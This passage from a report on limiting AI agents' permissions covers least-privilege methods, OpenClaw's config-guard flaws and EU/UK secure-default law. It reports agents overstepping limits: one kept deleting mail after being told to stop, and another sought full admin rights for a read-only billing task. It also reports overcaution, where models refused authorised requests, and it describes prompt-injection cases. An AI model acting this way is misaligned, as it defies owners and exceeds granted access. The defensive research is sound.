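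Scoring scopes by the number of methods they allow can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose "Read" and "Send" have two methods in common, so that together they allow 14 different methods. If the "Full mailbox" scope allowed those 14 plus permanent deletion, its score would be 15. The pair would score 16, because the formula counts the two shared methods twice. The solver picks the lowest score, so it would choose the full scope and give the agent a power to delete mail that it doesn't need. Giving deletion a weight of 20 would raise the full scope's score to 34, and the solver would then choose the pair, but somebody would have to choose that weight. Zhu and colleagues allow for other ways of scoring scopes and leave the choice to later research.

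### How well MiniScope did

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Outlook, using requests written by a language model. For comparison, they gave five models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked each to find the smallest sufficient set. The three commercial models did so 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. The models did well on services where each method belongs to one scope, and much worse on those with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar.

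The comparison treated MiniScope's own solution as the correct answer, so MiniScope couldn't score worse than the models. The best model, GPT-5, also made fairly small mistakes, on average allowing 3% to 12% more methods than MiniScope, depending on the type of request. However, the solver cost much less to run. It added 1–6% to the time a task took, while using GPT-5 added about six cents to each request that involved several services.

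Using accurate documentation may matter more than the optimisation. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* simulated 23,448 jobs using Google services and found that taking the narrowest available scope at each step gave the smallest overall access in 98.8–99.5% of them.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to products already in use and found six connections in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting mail, although the product advertised only reading. A vendor could run this check before release, so customers would not have to do anything.

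MiniScope still depends on approval prompts while the agent is running. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, with no human participants, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how the simulated user answered.

Those prompts can reveal an attack. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests a broader scope, and an owner who wanted only a reply may wonder why. But an injected instruction produces no new prompt if it needs only permissions she has already granted, such as sending mail.

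The solver also takes the agent's plan as given, so if the plan includes an unnecessary step, MiniScope will find the smallest set of scopes that allows the whole plan, including that step.

### Removing one permission at a time

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the access at all. It studies the files of standing instructions that programmers keep in a project for coding agents. An attacker who adds text to such a file could tell the agent to copy passwords or upload private data before it starts work.

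Aletheia first has a model read the instruction file and list the permissions it requests. An agent then does a coding task in a sandbox with all of those permissions, and again with one removed. Each run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent sees the whole instruction file both times, so only its access changes. The same automated tests check both results. If both pass, the task didn't need the removed permission.

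In the paper's example, a programmer wants to rename a function, but the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the computer. Aletheia runs the task once with full permissions and three times with restricted permissions. When it blocks the connection, the agent can still rename the function, so the connection is unnecessary.

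Permissions can overlap, which complicates the test. Removing an agent's permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder. Aletheia therefore counts a passing result only if the removal reduced the agent's access.

Shi and colleagues counted instruction files rather than individual permissions. They found at least one unnecessary permission in each of the 314 malicious files they tested and in 3 of 85 harmless ones, so the total number of unnecessary permissions is at least 317. They tested every file on the same task, renaming one function, which obviously doesn't require uploading data. The result is good evidence that the method catches irrelevant requests, but it doesn't show how well it would handle permissions that are sometimes useful.

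To limit random differences, the researchers used the same model, settings, task, starting files and seed (a number that controls a program's random choices) for every run. They acknowledge that results could still vary, but they don't report repeating any runs. Chance evidently did little harm to the results for the malicious files, because a file can be flagged only if the full run passes, and all 314 of those runs passed.

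Chance could matter more on a harder task. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time with a permission and 50% of the time without it. If Aletheia ran the agent once each way, both runs would succeed 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of the time, and in those cases Aletheia would classify a very useful permission as unnecessary. Repeating the runs would reveal the difference but cost more. The current procedure took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per harmless file on average.

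A failed run is even harder to interpret, since the agent may have failed for some other reason. Aletheia finds excess permissions but does not establish the smallest sufficient set, so an operator cannot safely remove everything it identifies. For example, an agent with two editing tools can manage without one of them, but not without both.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to skills like those OpenClaw uses. Of 68,312 skills from public stores, 6,590 (9.6%) took an action beyond what some realistic request called for. One skill for tracking working hours also sent its reports to a stranger on Telegram. The system uses a model instead of automated tests to judge whether the job still got done, and the researchers attribute most of its mistakes to the instability of models.

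### Learning roles from many experiments

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use removal tests to design reusable roles, each with its own set of tools. They define how necessary a tool is as a difference between two probabilities:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

The other available tools stay the same in both cases. Estimating probabilities handles randomness better than comparing two single runs, because a tool that only improves the odds gets a score between 0 and 1.

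One example is an assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, for a company's technical staff. Its job was to find out from the logs why a software release had failed and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, a necessity of 0.88. Removing the tool for running commands made no detectable difference, even though the assistant had used it in 31% of its unrestricted runs. Without it, the assistant read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. A designer who relied on usage records would have kept a dangerous tool that the job didn't need. But the researchers ran only 64 experiments on this job, too few to detect small effects across 47 tools.

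Testing every combination of 47 tools would take about 141 trillion experiments. PRISM instead runs 512 for each set of test tasks and trains a model to predict the rest. Its predictions were correct 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% of the time when only 20–40% of the tools remained. The second figure matters more because PRISM is meant to produce roles with few tools.

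PRISM then groups tasks that need similar tools. This produced about seven roles on average, with 9.9 tools per role instead of 45.7. When a new request arrives, another model assigns it to a role based on its description. If the assignment is uncertain, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user has to approve any others.

Agents restricted in this way completed 78.2% of their tasks, compared with 79.4% for agents with every tool, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The figures are averages over four models and five repetitions, on 325 simulated tasks from three public test sets, each with its own way of judging success.

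The researchers also report that the "blast radius", the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach, fell from 100% to 15.9%. To measure it, they mapped which tools could pass information to which others. They assumed that the attacker would take over the agent through whichever tool gave the best starting point, then counted the high-risk tools within reach. In the bug-report example, an attacker could reach only the tool for creating reports, which is 1 of 21 high-risk tools, or about 5%.

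This measure gives every high-risk tool the same weight. At the bakery, an agent whose only high-risk tool issued refunds would have a small blast radius but could still empty the account. A test with actual attacks is more convincing. In 486 prompt injection cases, agents with every tool carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that required the power to change something.

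### When the service offers nothing narrower

A solver can only choose among the scopes that a service provides. *Beyond OAuth* explains that scopes apply to a kind of operation, not the particular one a task calls for, so a scope for sending mail usually covers every recipient. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for limits at several levels, including the recipient, the payment amount and how much data the agent gets back. MiniScope could add some of these limits, since every call passes through it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of restricting Slack messages to one channel. They left such limits optional because they feared that more detailed prompts would make people approve everything.

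Sometimes the available scopes are broad in different ways. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud services | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Neither scope contains the other, so *Incomparable Minima* counts both as minimal. A solver that minimizes the number of methods would select the first, although it allows more than twice as many changes. A company worried about leaks might also prefer the first, while one worried about deleted data would want the second.

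Minimal choices of permissions for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's service for app developers, one minimal choice allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247. Microsoft's risk ratings for its own permissions don't always reflect such differences. Microsoft gives the same top rating to two permissions that are each enough for one administrative task, although one reaches 11 parts of the system and the other 355.

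*Incomparable Minima* recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. That would help a security specialist, but the bakery owner has no basis for choosing between them. The services could help her more by adding narrower scopes. Until they do, the maker of her agent would have to choose for her.

### Permissions that a task needs only occasionally

A removal test covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include. Suppose one in 100 invoices contains a mistake that the agent can fix only with permission to edit customer records. If the tests use 30 randomly chosen invoices, the chance that none has the mistake is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The permission would probably look unnecessary, and without it the agent would get stuck a few weeks later.

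SkillScope deals with this by making unnecessary actions conditional instead of deleting them. For example, a skill can still send a report to Telegram, but only if the user asks. This avoids breaking a legitimate feature, though the agent's model has to decide whether the condition applies. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM works best when tasks stay similar. As new kinds of work arrive, its success rate would fall and it would prompt for confirmation more often.

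### Minimal sets that are still dangerous

MiniScope's formula doesn't account for the danger of combining permissions, such as reading private mail and sending it, because it adds up a separate penalty for each scope. A designer could add a variable y that must be 1 whenever the agent can both read and send, and attach a penalty to it. This wouldn't change the result for the reply in the earlier example, because every solution lets the agent read and send, so the penalty would apply to all of them. The danger comes from the task, so reducing it requires a measure such as limiting who can receive the reply, rather than a better choice of scopes.

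Taking combinations of tools into account does help when a task can be done in several ways, because sets that work equally well can leave the owner exposed to very different degrees. PRISM includes a step that looks for the set of tools that gives an attacker the least reach. Without that step, the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%, while the success rate barely changed.

Dangerous combinations of permissions can also arise between agents. The bakery might use one agent to record requests from customers' emails in a spreadsheet, and another to read the spreadsheet and issue refunds. Each would pass a test for unnecessary permissions, yet a stranger's email could influence a refund. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the permissions of all an organisation's agents together, before the agents run, to find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign.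 PRISM and MiniScope each cover only one agent.

### What the owner still has to decide

| Method | What the operator decides | What somebody else has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Whether to grant each new scope, and whether to do so once, for the session or permanently | Accurate lists of what each scope allows, and a sensible measure of risk |
| Aletheia | Whether to keep using an instruction file that it has flagged | A safe copy of the project and tests that recognise a correct result |
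| PRISM | Whether to allow extra tools when the right role is unclear, which happened in 6.8% of sessions | Realistic practice tasks, a list of high-risk tools and an acceptable failure rate |

MiniScope requires the most from the owner. Its prompts use the services' own descriptions of their scopes, and Android users often misunderstood similar descriptions. If she chooses "always allow" to stop the prompts, the agent keeps the scope in later sessions. She can withdraw it, but only between sessions, according to Michael and Roesner.

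Aletheia gives her fewer but harder decisions. A flagged file requests more permissions than the tested task needs, which doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. She also couldn't run the test herself, because it is hard to check automatically whether a payment reminder is polite and accurate, and a trial run mustn't send real emails or refund real customers.

PRISM would suit her best if the maker of her agent did the experiments. The maker could build a simulated shop, test common jobs such as chasing invoices, and ship a small set of tools for each. PRISM's current version also offers an administrator several sets of tools for each role, and the maker would have to choose one for her too. None of the three papers tested its method on people without technical training.

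All three methods work out what access an agent needs for a job, such as giving refunds, but she would still have to decide whether the agent should do that job at all.

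## Stopping an agent from loosening its own controls

Permissions protect the bakery owner only while they stay in place. Many agents can change their own settings, which is convenient for owners because telling an agent to use a cheaper model is easier than editing a configuration file. But these agents may also be able to remove their own limits.

An agent's controls can loosen in three ways. The agent may change its own permissions, for instance by switching off its sandbox after a command fails. It may keep its permissions as they are but use or grant more access than a task needs, such as making an employee an administrator when he only needs to see the bills. Or the owner may ask for a dangerous setup, such as removing the login because her phone won't connect. Software can stop an agent from switching off its own sandbox, and this takes no control away from the owner. Refusing the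 owner's request is harder to justify, because the agent is supposed to work for her.

### A list of forbidden settings that fell behind

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent could edit the configuration of its own gateway through a built-in tool. Only the owner's sessions had the tool, and a guard rejected changes to settings on a protected list. The developers maintained the list by hand and added settings to the program faster than they updated the list. According to the security advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), an agent could therefore change unlisted settings that affected how it ran commands, where it forwarded credentials and what its operator allowed, and these changes could survive a restart.

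The developers first extended the list of protected settings. Version 2026.4.20 added the sandbox, plugins, the gateway's login and several other groups of settings, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026). The list was still incomplete, so in version 2026.4.23 the developers replaced it with a list of settings that the agent may change. The new list contains a few prompt and model settings, and the rules on whether the agent waits to be mentioned in a group chat before replying. The guard rejects every other change.

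Suppose the developers later add a setting called "backup address", which determines where the gateway sends a nightly copy of the owner's conversations, and forget to update the guard. The old guard would let the agent change the setting because it isn't on the list of forbidden settings. The new guard fails closed, meaning it would block the change until a developer adds the setting to the list of permitted settings.

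A list of permitted settings is safer than a list of forbidden ones because a setting that developers forget to add stays off-limits to the agent, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program gains 50 settings in a year. Ten are sensitive, the agent could usefully change the other 40, and the developers overlook one setting in ten. A list of forbidden settings would then let the agent change one sensitive setting, while a list of permitted settings would stop it from changing four harmless ones.

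The new guard had limits too. Even a short list of permitted settings needs care, because prompt and model settings influence how an agent behaves. The guard also covered only one way to change the configuration. An agent that can run any command with its owner's rights can probably edit the configuration file directly, and OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, according to documentation from May 2026. The guard therefore mattered most to operators who had already restricted their agents' commands.

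Only the owner's sessions had the tool, but the GitHub Advisory Database still rated the flaw as high severity because OpenClaw's security model treats the owner as trusted but not the language model acting for her. This distinction matters for the expected-harm sum because the sum assumes that operators choose their configurations, and an agent that edits its own settings can move its owner into a more dangerous configuration that she never chose.

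### Who approves a change now

OpenClaw has since removed the tool's ability to change settings at all, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. To make a lasting change, an agent now sends a request to a separate setup agent, which can carry out only defined operations, such as installing a plugin or changing one setting.

In documentation from August, OpenClaw required a person to approve each of these requests in the operator's own interface. Even with approval, the agent still could not change a short list of settings, including those that hold credentials. This was again a list of forbidden settings, but leaving one off did less harm because the owner would at least get a prompt before it changed.

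The newer documentation describes more permissive behavior. If the requesting agent has "Full Access", OpenClaw now applies permitted changes automatically unless the operator has required approval. Full Access seems to be the default, so an owner who never adjusts anything would see no prompt. She can require approval for every change with a single setting, but she has to know that it exists.

Asking the user to approve changes to an agent's settings can be useful even when the agent may already run any command. Such a change gives the agent little new power, but a bad setting can weaken every later session, whereas a bad command does its damage once.

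OpenClaw advises operators to withhold the gateway tool, the tool for scheduling future jobs and two others from any agent that handles untrusted content. This advice applies to the bakery's agent because it reads email from strangers. The owner would have to add a line to a configuration file to follow the advice.

### Two agents that went too far

Protecting an agent's configuration doesn't stop it from misusing access it already has. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude instead tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the company's whole cloud account, which would have included access to the bills. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because it didn't match the request. The agent hadn't tried to change its own settings, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attack.

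In the other case, which Yan recounts briefly, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. It began deleting messages anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. She was experienced and her instruction was clear, but the agent's credential evidently allowed deletion, so her messages were protected only by an instruction that the model could fail to follow. A credential without permission to delete would have protected them even if the agent ignored everything she wrote.

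### How often agents choose more power than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 simulated tasks to measure how common this is, which two incidents can't show. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager, and any of its six tools can do it. Three make the change through the personnel system's normal process, with its checks and records. The other three have far more power, such as the ability to write directly to the employee database.

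In the test, each ordinary tool also returns a temporary error the first time the agent uses it, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count its choice as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 2.6%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest, 64.9%. All eleven predate the current leading models, so today's rates may differ.

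Errors caused most of these choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 53 times, only five of them before an error. When two open models later took the same test with every tool working, they used a powerful tool in 6% and 8% of tasks, compared with 63% and 57% when the ordinary tools failed at first. The 30% figure therefore applies to agents that run into errors and shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work. But errors are common in a small business too. If the accounting program is briefly unavailable, the owner would want her agent to wait a minute and try again, but many of these models would have looked for a way round it.

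### Telling the agent what its tools can do

Most tool descriptions don't state how much power a tool has. In their proposal for pricing permissions, Parkinson and colleagues suggested showing an agent the cost of each permission. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on the same 544 tasks. They labelled each tool, for example "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10", but set no budget, and the agent could ignore the labels. They also tried telling the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after a failure before using a stronger one.

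The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show what each measure contributed:

| Added to the standard prompt | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 77% | 19% |
| Labels | 19% | 73% | 22% |
| Instruction | 10% | 54% | 40% |
| Labels and instruction | 3% | 39% | 51% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. In one task, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, each failed, and it then used the same powerful one. It retried the first tool only when it had both the labels and the instruction, and the retry worked. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not reduce early use in any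 of the eight models tested.

Caution can also leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but with the standard prompt it finished only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but a busy owner might give the agent more access so that it stops reporting errors.

### Training agents to use less

Recognising a malicious request is evidently a different skill from carrying out a legitimate one with no more privilege than it needs. Yang and colleagues tested an existing safety training method on two small models. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 0% to 80% in one model and from 22% to 86% in the other. But over-privileged choices fell only slightly in the first model, from 69% to 63%, and rose in the second, from 50% to 61%.

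Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised them for using powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65% to 27%, and its scores on general ability tests barely changed. The training tasks were different from the test tasks, but the researchers built both in the same way.

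In August 2026, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reported a broader attempt with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each of the 1,500 training tasks had limits on how much of six kinds of power it justified: changing things, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many items, and leaving lasting effects. Training penalised only the power used beyond those limits. For example, if the task was to read a bug report and suggest a repair, the model was penalised for changing a file but not for reading.

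On 500 new, similar tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess power rose from 64% to 98%, and the share that succeeded with excess power fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. The other two reached about 86% on a smaller set of tasks.

The improvement did not carry over to Yang and colleagues' test. With that test's standard prompt, the model made over-privileged choices in 45% of tasks both before and after training. The researchers then trained it on another 400 tasks, half of them written to resemble that test, and the rate fell to 38%, or 27% with an instruction to prefer low privilege. Training seems to help most in situations like those the model was trained on, which an owner's accounts and requests may not resemble. The researchers present the training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

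### Authorised and unauthorised requests

An agent also has to recognise when to refuse a request. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests at a fictional consulting firm. The two requests in a pair are worded identically, but only one is authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to send somebody a personnel file has permission to access such files in one case but not in the other. In other pairs, the request comes from a document written by either a verified colleague or an outsider. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the authorised request and not the other, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

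| | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests not carried out | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authorisation | 61% | 40% | 6% |
| User's permissions and document's author shown | 63% | 86% | 49% |
| The same, and software blocks every unauthorised action | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Without information about who had permission, the models could only guess. This is a realistic condition. Siu and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three related programs did not give the model a list of what the user was allowed to do.

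With the information, the models refused far more unauthorised requests but were no better at completing authorised ones. In 22% of 500 sampled failures on authorised requests, the model refused because the material was sensitive (for example, "this is HR data"), although the user had permission to use it. In another 12%, the model wrongly claimed that some authorisation was missing. Results varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, while four models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones.

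The last row of the table is calculated by assuming perfect enforcement. That assumption is realistic where software can look up a user's permissions. Enforcement is much harder when the request comes from a document, because the software would have to trace which text caused the agent to act.

### When the operator asks for something unsafe

None of these experiments shows what an agent does when its owner asks it to remove a login. The closest is the part of SudoBench where a verified user requests something she isn't permitted to do. When the models could see her permissions, they got both requests in a pair right 52% of the time. But the bakery's owner is permitted to do everything, so her permissions would never give the agent a reason to refuse, and it would have to recognise that a permitted action is a bad idea.

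The evidence about apps built by coding agents is anecdotal. Yang and colleagues mention reports of apps that seem to work but give users too much access or expose their private uploads. They cite one Reddit post by someone who had examined four start-ups. The post doesn't establish how common such faults are, whether the agents warned anyone, or whether the founders had asked the agents to drop a check that was getting in the way.

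Researchers could test this directly by pairing scenarios, as SudoBench does. An operator would ask an agent to turn off the login, once on a spare machine with no network connection and once on a rented server that holds customer records. Researchers would record whether the agent obeyed, warned the operator, refused or suggested something safer. They would also need to continue the conversation for a few turns, because an operator who gets a warning may repeat the request.

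### Refusal by the model and refusal by code

A model can consider circumstances that a fixed rule ignores, such as whether the machine is connected to anything, and can explain the danger in words the owner understands. But its judgement is uneven, as SudoBench shows, and text written by others can influence it. When Siu and colleagues put false claims of authority into documents, the models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs, despite instructions to trust only the labels supplied by the surrounding program.

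Controls written in code give the same answer every time, and instructions in an email can't change them. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, doesn't let any standing permission rule approve the deletion of certain critical folders. But code handles only the cases its developers anticipated, and only when the agent acts through a route the code controls. It also can't make an over-cautious agent do legitimate work.

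Code is therefore the better choice for the few settings that an agent almost never has a good reason to change, such as its own sandbox and the gateway's login. If the code wrongly refuses a change to one of these, the owner loses a few minutes. Many more actions, such as granting an employee access to a folder, are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A fixed rule would block too many of them, so they need some judgement by a model or a person.

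### The owner's right to configure her own machine

Many operators will object that the computer is theirs. They may have good reasons for an unusual setup, and a program that overrides their choices is patronizing. OpenClaw's developers accepted part of this argument when they brought back the no-login option for local use. Strict refusals may also drive some operators to a product with no checks.

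The objection is strongest when only the owner could be harmed, but the bakery's computer also holds customers' addresses and employees' pay records, and those people never agreed to the risk. More importantly, the owner's right to remove a login doesn't mean that her agent should be able to do it. The agent may have misunderstood her, or may be acting on a stranger's email. A product can leave the decision to her and still require her to make it somewhere the agent can't act. Claude Code's hard deny on sending out secrets works this way, though it doesn't protect an owner who pastes in a command she doesn't understand.

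A confirmation outside the agent's control is easier to use. When an OpenClaw agent with restricted access requests a change, the owner gets a summary with the choices "Allow once" and "Deny", or a command to type. Replying "yes" in the conversation does not count, so the agent can't mistake an answer to another question for consent. Her approval covers only the change shown, and OpenClaw cancels the request after ten minutes or if the agent's run ends. This shows that the owner made the decision, but not that she understood it. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreach. To help her understand, the summary would have to name the setting and state the consequence of changing it, for example that anyone on the internet could control the agent.

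Some exceptions need to last only a short time. If the owner opens the control page to the internet for an hour each week, strangers can reach it 0.6% of the time, but if she forgets to close it, they can reach it all year. A product could close it for her. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, extra permissions expire automatically, and if an agent keeps needing the same one, the system prompts the owner to decide whether to make it permanent so she doesn't have to keep renewing it. Expiry reduces the risk by less than it reduces the exposure time, because an intruder who gets in during that one hour can still copy everything.

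Owners often ask for a dangerous setting only because they want to fix some other problem. For example, an owner might ask the agent to remove the login because her phone won't connect, when the agent could help her approve the phone as a new device instead. OpenClaw's setup agent has a guided process for this kind of problem, covering the gateway's address, its token or password, and access through the private network service Tailscale. It saves the new settings but applies them only when the gateway restarts, so a mistake doesn't cut off the conversation halfway through. A beginner won't know to ask for this process by name, so the agent has to start it when she says "get rid of the password".

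## Rules that make secure defaults the maker's duty

MongoDB, Amazon and OpenClaw's developers all chose to make their defaults safer, but only after many operators were already using the old ones. A law can require makers to set safe defaults before they sell a product. Other rules place the duty on the organisation that uses the product, which works only if somebody there understands security, and nobody at the bakery does.

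### Britain's ban on shared passwords

Many cameras, routers and other connected devices used to come with the same password on every unit, so anyone who looked it up could log in. Britain banned this on 29 April 2024. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), each device must have its own password or let the user set one. A maker can't number the passwords ("password1", "password2") or copy them from public information. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and the minimum period it will supply security updates for.

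The ban requires very little of the buyer. Strangers can't look up her camera's password even if she never opens the manual. But she can still choose a weak password herself, because the rules against guessable passwords cover only those the maker assigns.

Makers certify their own compliance, and retailers must check that the certificate exists, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*. ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, describes its approach in *Regulations* as risk-based, "pragmatic and proportionate".

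No published study seems to have measured how the ban has affected devices. EM360Tech reports that the consumer group Which? counted 2,684 attempts in one week to guess weak passwords on five household devices, or about 77 a day for each device. That count shows the threat is real, but not how many devices became safer. The ban's effect may also be hard to isolate. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (2024) that such bans benefit people everywhere, and notes that California's took effect in 2020. If makers sell the same improved device in every country, researchers have no unaffected country to compare with Britain. The government must publish its first review by late April 2029.

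The ban excludes most laptops and desktop computers, so it wouldn't protect the bakery owner's agent. It also exempts API keys, credentials that agents rely on heavily. Passwords shared by thousands of strangers are an easy case for a law because almost nobody benefits from them. Permission to send mail is harder to regulate because some owners need it and others don't.

### What EU law requires

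The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more products, including most commercial software that people install. Annex I requires makers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", including "the possibility to reset the product to its original state". The reset could help an owner who has loosened several settings and can't remember which.

The only exception to this requirement is for tailor-made products, where the maker and a business customer can agree otherwise. A company that sells the same agent to thousands of shops can't use this exception. But a consultant who builds an agent just for the bakery could ask the owner to sign away the secure default in a contract she doesn't understand.

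Fermigier (2026) reports in *Cyber Resilience Act* that an open-source working group, based on European Commission guidance, regards merely installing and configuring existing software as a service. If so, a consultant could open the bakery's control page to the internet for her without having a maker's duties under the Act.

The Act doesn't list the settings that count as secure. Each maker has to assess its product's risks and decide how the requirements apply. Official technical standards would give makers something firmer to follow, but the EU had published none for the Act by mid-September 2026, according to Fermigier. Several other requirements in Annex I are more specific, and they suggest what a regulator might expect of an agent:

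| Requirement in Annex I | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces | The control page accepts no connections from the internet at first |
| Protect the configuration from changes the user hasn't authorised | An injected instruction can't switch off the sandbox |
| Process only the data necessary for the product's purpose | A tool for summarising invoices doesn't read the whole mailbox |
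| Where applicable, install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out | Fewer owners run versions with known flaws |
| Record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out | The owner can find out what the agent changed |

The right-hand column is an interpretation that no court has tested, because these requirements don't apply yet. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Makers have already had to report serious security incidents and actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanislavova (2026) in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

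An agent released in 2026 might keep an unsafe default after the deadline, in a part that later updates don't change. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that a new version of a program counts as a new product only if it is a "substantial modification". Even then, the maker of a program that was on sale before the deadline doesn't have to bring the whole program into compliance.

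The Act also gives test versions some leeway, which matters because AI companies often release new agents as previews. Its preamble lets makers release unfinished software for as long as they need to test it and gather feedback, but they should first assess the risks and meet the security requirements as far as possible. A company that left an agent in "beta" for years would have trouble relying on this leeway.

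### When free software counts as commercial

The Act applies to free and open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the program is the clearest case. A free program can also count as commercial if its maker uses it to sell other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. According to Orrick, offering paid support separately doesn't by itself make a program commercial.

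Donations are less clear. The preamble lists donations that exceed a product's costs among the possible signs of commercial activity, but exempts donations accepted without any intention of making a profit. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit even if donations exceed costs, unless they work in practice like a price.

Whoever controls a free program's releases is responsible for it, so a volunteer who contributes a few lines of code has no duties. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use may be a "steward", with lighter duties. Fermigier notes that stewards face no fines.

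Companies that sell one edition of a program and give another away have a harder time working out whether they count as stewards. In the English text, a steward must be an organisation "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out any company that makes a commercial product. Fermigier points out that the French text has "other than the manufacturer", which excludes only the maker of the product in question. The guidance goes further than either text by letting a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one, but it isn't binding and the Commission can revise it.

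### Three agents under the EU rule

The Act treats a paid program on a laptop, a website and a free project run by volunteers very differently, even though the bakery owner could get much the same help from any of them.

| Agent | Does the secure-default rule apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Paid agent installed on her laptop | Yes, for new products from December 2027 | Whether it covers the permissions suggested during setup |
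| Hosted agent that she uses in a browser | Generally no | Whether adding an app brings the company's servers within the Act |
| Free agent run by volunteers | No, if nobody supplies it commercially | At what point paid services or donations make it commercial |

The maker of the paid agent might argue that the agent is secure by default because it starts with no accounts connected. But the owner will connect her mail within minutes, and the setup screen may have "full access" already selected. A regulator could reasonably treat that selection as part of the default configuration, though the wording doesn't settle the question.

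The Act's coverage also depends on who runs the language model. If the agent's maker runs it, the model's servers probably count as "remote data processing", which the Act covers when the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The ORC Working Group's *What is considered remote data processing?*, a draft answer from an open-source group, takes a similarly broad view of features that process data remotely. But the preamble excludes cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility. If the maker rents another company's model, the Act may cover the program on the deployer's laptop but not the model that controls it.

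The hosted agent runs entirely on the company's servers. Orrick explains that remote software regularly falls outside the Act, since the customer never receives a product to install. A separate EU directive on network security applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger, but it concerns how they manage risks and has no equivalent rule about default settings. If the company adds a desktop app, the Act covers the app and may also cover the servers it depends on, so the same unsafe default could be unlawful in the app but lawful in the browser.

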